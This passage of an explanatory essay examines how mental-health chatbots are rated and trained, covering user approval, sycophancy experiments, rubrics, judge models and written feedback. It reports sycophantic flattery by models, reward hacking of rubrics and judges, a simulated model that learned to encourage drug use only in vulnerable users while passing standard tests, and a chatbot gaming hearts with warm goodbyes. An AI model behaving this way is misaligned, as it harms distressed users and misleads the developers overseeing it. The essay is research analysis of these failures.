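But when the researchers asked the members of the public where they would rather take their own mental health questions, 76% preferred a human therapist and nobody strongly preferred AI. Among the therapists, 70% were "extremely unlikely" to recommend AI for the kind of advice given in therapy sessions. People can evidently prefer a text even when they trust its source less, so a developer who collected only scores for the text would miss the distrust.

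The comparison was not quite fair to therapists, because their answers on a public message board may be worse than what they would offer their own clients. The AI answers were also much longer. Wang and colleagues stress that the ratings measure how raters perceived the answers, and that poorly rated answers may still have more therapeutic value than highly rated ones.

Replacing users with therapists would therefore have changed little here, at least on these broad questions. The experts in Chi and colleagues' study looked for named behaviours, and clinical training probably helps more with that than with judging whether an answer is likeable.

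### When the conflict is the user's own

The lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study did not score the more endorsing replies noticeably higher. If clients rated replies the same way, their approval would do little to prevent endorsement, but training on it would not necessarily produce more. Experiments in which people discuss their own lives suggest that they favor endorsing replies, which would be a worse problem.

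These experiments concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it is by giving 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

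They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. One version endorsed the person's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. Across the experiments, some participants described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

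This evidence suggests that a client who received V would be more likely to press thumbs-up and less likely to call their sister. But the experiment had no neutral chatbot, so the disapproving one may have caused part of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral version, using a second model to remove validating language from the replies. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. These outcomes differ somewhat from how right people feel, but the result suggests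 that one agreeable conversation may do less damage than the comparison with a disapproving chatbot implies.

In their three-week main experiment, they assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations with it about personal problems. Users of the sycophantic version felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful, but their emotional well-being was no better than that of users of the other versions. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people.

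That loss of satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. The more important finding for using approval as feedback is that helpfulness ratings went up and well-being did not. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

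Real conversations show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones in which it could distort users' beliefs or take over decisions that depend on their values. In some, Claude labelled people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe problems received a thumbs-up more often than average.

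The people who have such conversations may rate more generously, and the data can't show how they would have rated a more careful reply. But the researchers also found that some users sent messages the chatbot had written for them and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would not have reflected that later regret.

### What a model learns from approval

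Williams and colleagues gave an early demonstration of what training on this kind of approval can do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe. In therapy-like conversations, a simulated user described a temptation, such as returning to drugs, and the model replied. A language model playing the user then rated the reply positive or negative. The researchers had instructed it to approve of replies that supported the harmful wish. They trained Llama to give more replies like those that earned approval and fewer like those that did not, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

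Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging violence, theft and drug use, and sometimes explaining how to go about it.

Realistically, not every user would reward such replies, so the researchers tried a version in which only 2% did and the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to encourage harmful wishes in the 2% and still treated everyone else properly. It could tell them apart because the conversations included background about each user, which portrayed the 2% as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, though the result did not depend on that particular cue. The model scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the harmful behaviour appeared only with a few users.

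Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to prevent harmful replies, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples. Having another model filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, but the model being trained still learned to give harmful replies from the borderline examples that got through.

The simulation shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but it does not measure how many real people give it. The researchers chose the 2% figure and decided what those users would approve of. They did not repeat the experiment with real users, partly because it would have been unethical to risk teaching a chatbot to encourage someone's drug use.

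Later evidence from real users is less extreme. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart, and added its scores to those of reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a version that gave hearts a small weight received 9.7% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, and a version with a larger weight received 28% more. Both scored somewhat lower on helpfulness and safety, and their tone became more "positive and bubbly". The reward model for hearts also sometimes penalised correct refusals, since users rarely give refusals a heart.

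When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model began to end its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so a warm goodbye is an easy way to get one. The goodbye is harmless in itself, but it shows the model learning to create moments when users tend to show approval, instead of learning to give better answers.

OpenAI had a more serious failure with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

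Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the model based on the users' reactions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and later described the release as "the wrong call".

This is the clearest public case in which user approval outweighed expert doubts, although it doesn't prove that the thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI thinks that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. The company does not report how much each change contributed.

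In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with users who soon regret what a chatbot encouraged. It may help less with sycophancy in general, because people in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial still felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot after three weeks, and that feeling had grown.

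### What asking costs the client

Even if clients could judge replies perfectly, they would have to do it while unwell. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe patients as already carrying a heavy mental load. A depressed client may manage a thumbs-up but not an explanation of what a reply got wrong, and someone who has just written about wanting to die should probably not be asked to rate the conversation.

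Ratings also raise a privacy problem, because developers can't learn from a rating without the text it refers to. Each of Han and colleagues' training examples included up to ten turns of the conversation before the reply. If the client with the silent sister gave a reply one heart, the family's history could end up in a training set, including details about the sister, who never agreed to it. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues warn that language models can memorise parts of their training data and later disclose them.

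A client in distress cannot easily weigh that risk before agreeing. Developers could ask for consent at a calmer time and let people withdraw it, but they would have less data from the moments when reply quality matters most.

Researchers who study these effects face the same difficulty. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, explains that the study kept to fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit participants' distress and the sensitive details they would disclose. That was responsible, but it leaves open how sycophancy affects people in a crisis.

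Most users never give feedback. Only about 0.1% of replies from Meta's chatbot received a heart, and these were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, including those where users were bonding with the AI. A lack of feedback is hard to interpret, and users who don't give it can differ from those who do.

Suppose 1,000 clients receive reply Q, which questions their view of the sister, and it helps 600 of them and hurts 400. If 5% of those it helped leave a rating but only 1% of those it hurt do, because the rest have closed the chat, the developer will see 30 thumbs-up and four thumbs-down. The reply will have 88% approval even though it helped only 60% of clients. The bias could also go the other way if angry clients are more likely to respond. In either case, more data would not correct it, because the same kinds of clients would still be underrepresented.

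Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that groups of patients could volunteer as raters, much as people volunteer for clinical trials. Volunteers could give proper consent, work when they felt well enough, and stop when they liked. But if they rated other people's conversations, they would not know the facts, which is the client's main advantage. They would do better to rate their own, though people willing and able to volunteer may still differ from those who are not.

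Developers could also make better use of a client's few seconds of attention by asking about things the client already knows, such as whether a reply misunderstood the situation with the sister or suggested something the client couldn't do. The answers don't depend much on how flattering the reply was, and a clinician reading the transcript would have to guess them.

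## Can detailed rubrics supply the missing standard?

Raters agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones, as the project by Pillai and colleagues suggested. A rubric therefore replaces "Is this reply good?" with a list of smaller questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how developers now use such lists to train models on tasks without a checkable answer.

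### From a list of criteria to a reward

HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chatbots, made the approach well known. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for good answers, and a judge model checks which criteria each answer meets.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the same idea for training. Each prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and each criterion has a weight: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. "Pitfall" criteria, such as "The response avoids misinformation", have a weight of 0.9. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

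reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The model in training writes 16 answers to each prompt, and this reward takes the place of a reward model's score.

One of their rubrics concerns a patient with dangerously acidic blood who needs sodium bicarbonate. To meet the essential criteria, an answer must apply the right formula and recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. A judge model can check both against a reference answer.

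The researchers also tried showing the judge model the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10, which worked somewhat better than adding up fixed weights. They compared this version with training without a rubric and tested the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Source of the training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge model's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge model's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
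| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly worked better than unguided scores here, and rubrics written by a model that had a good answer to work from were about as useful as the physicians' rubrics. In a separate comparison, one generic list for all prompts did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

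Some of the gain may come from the models learning how to score well on this kind of test. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, and the same small judge model, GPT-4o mini, supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. But training on science rubrics also improved results on multiple-choice science questions by up to 7% in relative terms. Those questions have fixed answers, so the models had learned more than how to get high scores from the judge.

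### A rubric for the sister message

Nobody has a reference answer for the client whose sister never calls. A short rubric for that message, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used, might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | V | Q | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the silence hurts | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoids diagnosing the client or the sister | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
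| Asks whether the silence might have another explanation | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Suggests a concrete next step | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.66** | **0.90** | **0.41** |

Q wins, and two careful raters would probably agree on every mark. But a clinician who thinks this client first needs to feel believed would object to the third criterion. Small changes to the rubric produce different winners:

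| Change to the rubric | V | Q | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Third criterion becomes "Supports the client's account without questioning it" | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Third criterion removed | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Third criterion removed, and the weights for hurt and next step swapped | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

Raters could apply all four versions with near-perfect agreement. The clinicians still disagree, but whoever writes the rubric now settles their dispute by choosing the criteria and weights. This has an advantage over training on votes because anyone can read the third criterion and argue with it, whereas a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons may favour V or Q without anyone having decided that it should.

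The easiest way to get a rubric that everyone accepts is to remove the criterion that clinicians disagree about. V and Q then get the same score, so the rubric gives no guidance in training on the choice that divided the clinicians.

### OpenAI's written standards for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to sensitive conversations, which it calls taxonomies, and used them to teach ChatGPT and measure its progress. The guides set out ideal and undesired behaviour. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, analysing or rating the model's replies, or giving general advice.

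OpenAI then had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies and compare its updated GPT-5 model with GPT-4o. It also used automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, to compare the updated model with the previous version of GPT-5, from August 2025.

| Topic | Experts: fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests: replies that met the standard, previous GPT-5 → new GPT-5 |
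|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% |

In the automated tests in the first row, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%, while the experts found a fall of 39%. These two percentages have different baselines, so the gap between them does not show that the automated results are exaggerated.

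The expert ratings are still the better evidence, because the automated tests apply the taxonomies that also guided the training. But OpenAI reports only the relative change in those ratings, so a fall of 39% could mean that undesired replies went from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. OpenAI also chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so neither column describes everyday use.

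The experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. How good that is depends on how often they approved replies, which OpenAI does not report. If each expert approved 70% of replies, two experts would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. At 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range, kappa would then be (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.38. The ends of the range give 0.31 and 0.45.

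The result depends heavily on the assumed approval rate. If the raters approved half of the replies, 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. If they approved 85%, that agreement would be no better than chance. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair", which is a reasonable description of a kappa of 0.38.

Low agreement is not a good reason to dismiss the improvement, because random disagreement would add stray "undesired" verdicts to both models' replies and make the difference between them look smaller. It is a bigger problem for the standard itself. If two clinicians disagree about roughly a quarter of replies, a taxonomy that classifies every reply will contradict one of them on each of those replies.

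The right verdict can also depend on what the user wrote earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary-looking request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI therefore had a model write short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and trained ChatGPT to take such context into account. In OpenAI's own tests of long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe replies increased by 50%. Even an expertly written rubric would have missed many of those risks if it had been applied to one reply at a time.

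### Narrow criteria for suicide risk

The suicide-risk rubric that Bentley and colleagues tested, called VERA-MH, has a narrower subject. Its five parts cover whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them, guides the user to human help, holds a supportive conversation, and respects the limits of AI. A rater can check many of the criteria by looking at the text. For example, to get the best rating on asking about risk, the chatbot must ask at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when one is needed.

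The clinicians' alpha of 0.77 is much higher than that of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, even though those psychiatrists had a calibrated rubric. But nobody rated the same conversations with a vaguer rubric, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the criteria. Better evidence comes from comparing the parts of VERA-MH. Clinicians disagreed in 25% of cases overall but in 34% when they judged how well the chatbot guided users to human help. That part requires raters to decide whether the chatbot offered too many resources at once, or did enough about whatever was keeping the user from seeking help. Even with a rubric this specific, clinicians seem to agree less when a criterion calls for judgement.

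Four judge models also rated the conversations with the same form. Their alphas against the clinicians' majority verdict ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. When the researchers counted GPT-4o, one of the four, as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as before. GPT-4o therefore agreed with individual clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

The judge models did less well on the verdicts that matter most. When most of the clinicians found a high potential for harm, the models gave the same rating in only 77% to 85% of cases. A developer who relied on one of them would miss about 15% to 23% of the serious failures.

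VERA-MH also avoids a weakness of weighted rewards, because one serious fault is enough for the worst rating, and good behaviour elsewhere cannot make up for it. Under the formula from Gunjal and colleagues, a reply to the sister message could diagnose the sister with a personality disorder and still earn up to 2.0 of 2.9 points, or 69%. Averages can similarly hide rare failures. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, the best models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but their scores were a third lower in the worst case, and they remained unreliable in emergencies.

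Language models played the users in the VERA-MH conversations, which limits what the results show about real people. The researchers told each simulated user how openly to discuss suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched those instructions only 37% of the time. People who only hint at suicide are the hardest to detect, so a test needs to represent them reliably.

### Using therapists' scales on chatbots

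Psychotherapy already has detailed rubrics for whole sessions, and researchers have begun to apply them to AI systems. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) used the Cognitive Therapy Scale to rate a chatbot that gave one session of cognitive behavioral therapy to each of 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress. For comparison, the researchers pooled 18 studies that had used the scale to rate human therapists.

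Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the chatbot averaged 38.1 points out of 66 and the human therapists 40.3. The chatbot reached the pass mark of 40 in 30 of its 65 sessions. It did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on techniques specific to CBT, including identifying key beliefs, helping users make their own discoveries and adapting methods to the individual.

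The chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower than human therapists overall, but the result depends on which human studies are used for comparison. It did not differ significantly from the therapists in the six studies of high methodological quality, and it scored about half a standard deviation higher than those in the five of medium quality. The overall deficit must therefore come mainly from the weakest studies, which makes it unconvincing.

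The scores also have problems. The raters were trained graduate students who knew they were rating an AI system, and they read transcripts, although the scale's designers meant it for recordings. Herbener also told Dolan that chatbots may need new forms of assessment that take account of sycophancy. A scale written for people may have no item for sycophancy, which is much more typical of language models.

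*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* describes a similar project that scored full sessions on a scale for a different treatment. The paper warns that fluent therapeutic language does not necessarily reflect sound clinical judgement.

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) went further by using a scale for rating therapists as a training reward. A small language model held ten-turn conversations with simulated patients. A judge model scored each conversation on CBT skills from 0 to 6 and checked for four safety failures, such as not addressing a crisis.

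The training worked, at least as measured by the scale. Clinicians who did not know which version they were rating gave the model an average score of 0.15 out of 1 before training and 0.57 afterwards, equivalent to about 0.9 and 3.4 points out of 6, where 3 is satisfactory. The average rate of the four safety failures, also judged by clinicians, fell from 38% to 20%.

But Huang and colleagues left two of the scale's 11 skills out of the reward because two CBT practitioners, whom they had asked to score some of the same conversations, agreed too little on those skills. The two were guided discovery, in which the therapist uses questions to help clients examine their beliefs (alpha 0.23), and the application of CBT techniques (alpha 0.35).

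Leaving guided discovery out made the rubric more reliable, and the decision is understandable because a model can't learn much from scores that are mostly noise. But guided discovery is one of the skills that most distinguish CBT from sympathetic conversation. Reply Q attempts it, and Herbener and colleagues found that their chatbot was weak at helping users make their own discoveries. A model trained with this rubric could earn the maximum reward without learning that skill.

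The weights in this reward are also questionable. Each skill score is divided by 6 and added to the total, while each safety failure subtracts 0.1. One extra point on a single skill therefore adds about 0.17, which more than offsets the penalty for failing to address a crisis. Even this small penalty seems to have reduced safety failures. In an earlier version of the paper, removing it raised the failure rate from 13% to 43%, as measured by the judge model.

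These results don't show that the trained model would help people more, because the patients were simulated and even human therapists' competence scores barely predict how well their clients do.

### Judge models that agree and are wrong

All of these training methods rely on a judge model because clinicians cannot score thousands of conversations each day. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared how four judge models and three experts with psychiatric training scored replies to 1,000 mental health conversations, rating seven qualities from 1 to 5.

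All four judge models overrated empathy by 0.58 to 0.82 points. As with a lenient human rater, this bias matters less when ranking replies than when checking them against a fixed standard.

The judge models ranked the chatbots much as the experts did on guidance and informativeness, with ICCs for consistency of 0.85 to 0.95, but on safety the ICCs were only 0.26 to 0.69. Badawi and colleagues conclude that judge models cannot yet assess safety reliably. They may be right, but the experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, and differences that small can lower an ICC on their own.

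The good figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers averaged each chatbot's scores over all the conversations before calculating the ICCs. A judge model can be right about which of two chatbots gives better guidance on average and still often pick the wrong reply to a particular client, and training depends on choices between individual replies.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, tested such choices directly, using 118 CBT cases of six sessions each. Reward models and judge models had to pick the counsellor's original reply from flawed alternatives. Language models wrote the alternatives, adding subtle faults based on what real clients dislike about therapy, such as a therapist who doesn't listen. Three licensed CBT practitioners checked 200 pairs and chose the original 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

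The best-performing model overall preferred the original to a single flawed reply in 86% of cases, but put it ahead of four flawed replies in only 67%. Zhou and colleagues see this drop as a sign that pairwise tests overestimate reward models. But four comparisons also give a model four chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, 86% accuracy in each comparison would leave about 56% overall (0.8646⁴), which is lower than the model's actual score. The 67% figure is still more relevant to training, where a model has to compare many candidates.

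The models recognised obvious misconduct by the counsellor more easily than replies that might leave a client with less hope or more problems over time. On pairs, they averaged 85.8% accuracy for misconduct and 79.4% for replies with these longer-term effects. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy against four alternatives from 63% to 58%, while supplying relevant CBT material raised it to 66%.

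These results may overstate how well the models judge replies. The better reply always came from the original case, while the worse ones came from language models told to include a fault, so a reward model might partly be recognising the difference in style. The practitioners' high agreement is also less surprising when one reply contains a deliberate mistake. Neither V nor Q contains such a mistake, so the benchmark shows little about how well a judge model would choose between them.

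Judge models can agree with one another and still be wrong. In the VERA-MH study, repeated ratings by the same judge model agreed almost perfectly, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98, and the four models agreed with one another at 0.78. Yet each model missed a substantial share of the conversations that clinicians considered potentially harmful. Bentley and colleagues suggest pooling several judge models, partly because a model may favour its own replies. Pooling can reduce errors that differ between models, but if all the models overrate empathy, their average will too.

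### Learning to satisfy the list

A judge model's errors become more serious when another model is trained on its scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge model's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Training raises the total, and if bias is easier to increase than quality, the model being trained learns to exploit the bias. The paper lists wordiness and sycophancy among the known biases of judge models. For the sister message, a judge model biased toward agreement might score V too highly even under a rubric that favours Q.

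A rubric may be incomplete, which is a problem even if a judge model applies every criterion correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after it trained on rubrics. Strong judge models preferred the trained version when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. The paper explains that training can improve the listed qualities at the expense of unlisted ones, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. AI judges made both comparisons, so the result does not show whether people would have agreed.

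The same thing could happen in emotional support. A model trained on the sister rubric could open every reply by saying that the silence must hurt, then ask whether there might be another explanation, and finish by suggesting a text message. Each reply would meet all four criteria and earn a reward of 1.0. A client might be comforted the first time but feel insulted by the third conversation.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent a model from exploiting a rubric by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. To detect exploitation, the researchers also have a stronger judge model from a different family score the answers every 20 steps. If scores from the judge used in training rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge, since a constant bias in either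 judge could not make the scores move in opposite directions. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge is not ground truth. If both judges overrated warmth, a model could raise both scores by becoming more flattering, and the check would miss it.

*RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. This can help when the rubric's writer has forgotten something, such as a criterion against repetitive replies, but it is less useful when the writer left a criterion out because clinicians disagreed about it. For example, restoring the question about the sister's silence would make the sister rubric more complete only in the view of clinicians who think the question belongs there.

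## Can written comments, model answers and principles replace scores?

Whoever writes a rubric has to predict what might go wrong with a reply. A clinician who has just read reply V, which takes the client's side against the silent sister, can explain what is wrong with it. The clinician could also rewrite the reply or state a rule for all replies like it. Each option gives the model more to learn from than a score, which carries only two or three bits of information.

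### A supervisor's comment on reply V

Trainee therapists have always learned from comments. Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors*, worked with senior psychotherapy supervisors, each with more than 20 years of experience, to set down how they comment on a beginner's session. The resulting scheme has five parts. An invented supervisor might fill it in for reply V like this:

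| Part of the scheme | Comment on reply V |
|---|---|
| Is the reply appropriate? | No |
| Goal at this point | Help the client feel heard, and learn more before they decide anything |
| Areas to improve | Questions, suggestions |
| Alternative reply | "It hurts to be the one who always reaches out. What have things been like between you two over the years?" |
| What the reply does well | Empathy |

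The goal is the most useful part. If one clinician gives V a 2 and another gives it a 4, the scores don't show what each thought the reply should achieve, so nobody can tell whether they judged it differently or wanted different things for the client.

The researchers used the scheme to annotate 400 conversations. GPT-4 drafted the comments and two experienced practitioners corrected them. In 61% of cases in a trial, experts preferred comments made this way to ones experts wrote from scratch, and in another 20% they had no strong preference.

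The supervisors focused on listening skills that all therapies share, which helps explain why they could agree on one scheme. A supervisor cannot tell from that scheme which goal to write down for the client with the sister.

### Training on comments

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) describes an early way to train on written comments. A model summarised Reddit posts, and the researchers paid people to describe the most important fault in each summary. The model then used the comment to write five revisions of the summary. A language model estimated which revision best took the comment into account, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the chosen revisions.

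They also checked how much of the improvement came from the comments:

| Revision | People preferred it to the original summary | It fixed the fault in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Model revised without seeing the comment | 59% | 31% |
| Model saw the comment, revision picked at random | 64% | 50% |
| Model saw the comment, best of five revisions | 69% | 57% |

Comments helped, but simply telling the model to improve its summary produced a good part of the gain. Even the selected revisions left the main fault in place more than 40% of the time. These were old models, and current ones follow comments much better.

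The wording of the comments also mattered. In the team's first attempt, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), 100 comments were enough to bring a model to roughly human level at summarization. The researchers had written those comments themselves, and often spelled out what the better summary should contain. With 100 comments from paid workers, the method did worse than the model that had written the original summaries. "This misses the point" is a fair comment on V, but it contains little that a model could use to write something better.

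A later paper, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests two ways to train a model with written critiques. The model answers, receives a critique and tries again. One method trains it to give the improved answer on the first attempt, without a critique. The other trains it to predict the critique. On a story-writing test scored from 1 to 10, the untrained model averaged 4.2. Training on scores alone raised this to 6.8, and the two critique methods raised it to 8.8 and 8.4. The advantage was smaller on a broader writing test, where the best score-based training reached 6.3 and the critique methods reached 6.7 and 6.4.

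*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on pairs of replies and comments instead of scores, so that it learns which kind of reply gets which kind of comment. A user or developer can then request a reply that would get a particular comment, such as "correct and concise". In early experiments this matched or beat strong methods based on scores. In therapy, though, someone would have to choose the comment to aim for, and aiming for "made the client feel believed" would produce something closer to V than aiming for "helped the client see another side".

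The best evidence that comments add something comes from *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026). The researchers used comments to train a reward model, then used it to train a small language model to write short stories. Every few hundred training steps, an expert commented on new stories and the researchers updated the reward model. They compared the improvement with that from training directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 judgements.

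A reward model that learned from comments alone recovered about 80% of that improvement, as much as one that learned from both comments and scores. One that learned only from scores failed quickly, even with several times as much data. Within 200 training steps of each update, the language model was exploiting the reward model's errors and the expert's opinion of the stories was falling. Comments may work better because a reward model that has learned the expert's reasons is harder to exploit than one that has learned only the scores.

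The "expert" in this study was a larger language model, Claude Opus 4.1, and a model also wrote the critiques in Song and colleagues' study. A single model doesn't get tired and its preferences are roughly consistent, so neither study tested what happens when competent critics want different things. The 80% result also took 3,000 comments at the start and 1,500 more at each update. At ten minutes each, a clinician would need 500 hours to write the first 3,000.

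### Comments that users make anyway

Users often comment on a reply without meaning to, for example when they write "that's not what I asked". *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes how a model can learn from such messages without ratings. The method compares how likely the model is to produce each word of its original reply with and without the user's next message as input. Training then raises the probability of words that the message made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely.

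Researchers disagree about how useful these messages are. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on them improved results on an easy test but not on a harder one. It also found that a strong model did not necessarily do better when it used a user's complaint to rewrite an answer than when it answered again from scratch.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the comments do improve responses, but judge models fail to detect the improvement. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had two models revise the responses. Showing them the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a judge model comparing the two revisions chose the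 fixed one in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

If that is right, a developer who lets a judge model pick the "better" revision will often discard what the user contributed. Scheurer and colleagues' method partly avoids this, because their selecting model was shown the comment. But the 34% relies on a second judge model to decide which replies were fixed, and on real conversations that model agreed poorly with a human checker (kappa 0.24). The evidence is firmer for replies in which the researchers had planted a known error, where the kappa was 0.81. For those replies, the judge model that chose between revisions picked the larger model's fixed reply in 55% of cases.

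Many comments also apply only to the person who made them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the complaints sorted by a model, which classified only 48% as reasons to change the answer for everyone. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions being vegan has not shown that the recipe was bad. Similarly, a client who answers Q with "she's been like this since we were children" has supplied a fact about one sister. A model should not learn from this message to stop asking about other explanations.

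### Writing or correcting the reply

The supervisor could write a better reply instead of describing one. A written reply shows things that a comment leaves out, such as how long the reply should be, how to order its sentences and what not to say. It also lets therapists show knowledge they can't put into words, since they may be able to produce the right tone without being able to explain it.

But better examples don't always make better training material. In the summary experiment, the paid workers also wrote their own summaries, which dealt with the main fault 74% of the time, more often than the model's revisions did. Yet the model trained on revisions did slightly better: people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 31% of the time, compared with 29% for the model trained on the human-written ones. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that text resembling a model's own is easier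 for it to imitate. They got their best result, 51%, by combining training on revisions with a reward model trained on comparisons, so comparisons were still useful alongside comments.

Writing also costs more than scoring. The summary project spent $40,000 on about 6,400 posts, or roughly $6 each, which covered comparisons, comments, written summaries and evaluation. Clinicians charge more, and could write replies to only a small share of the situations clients bring.

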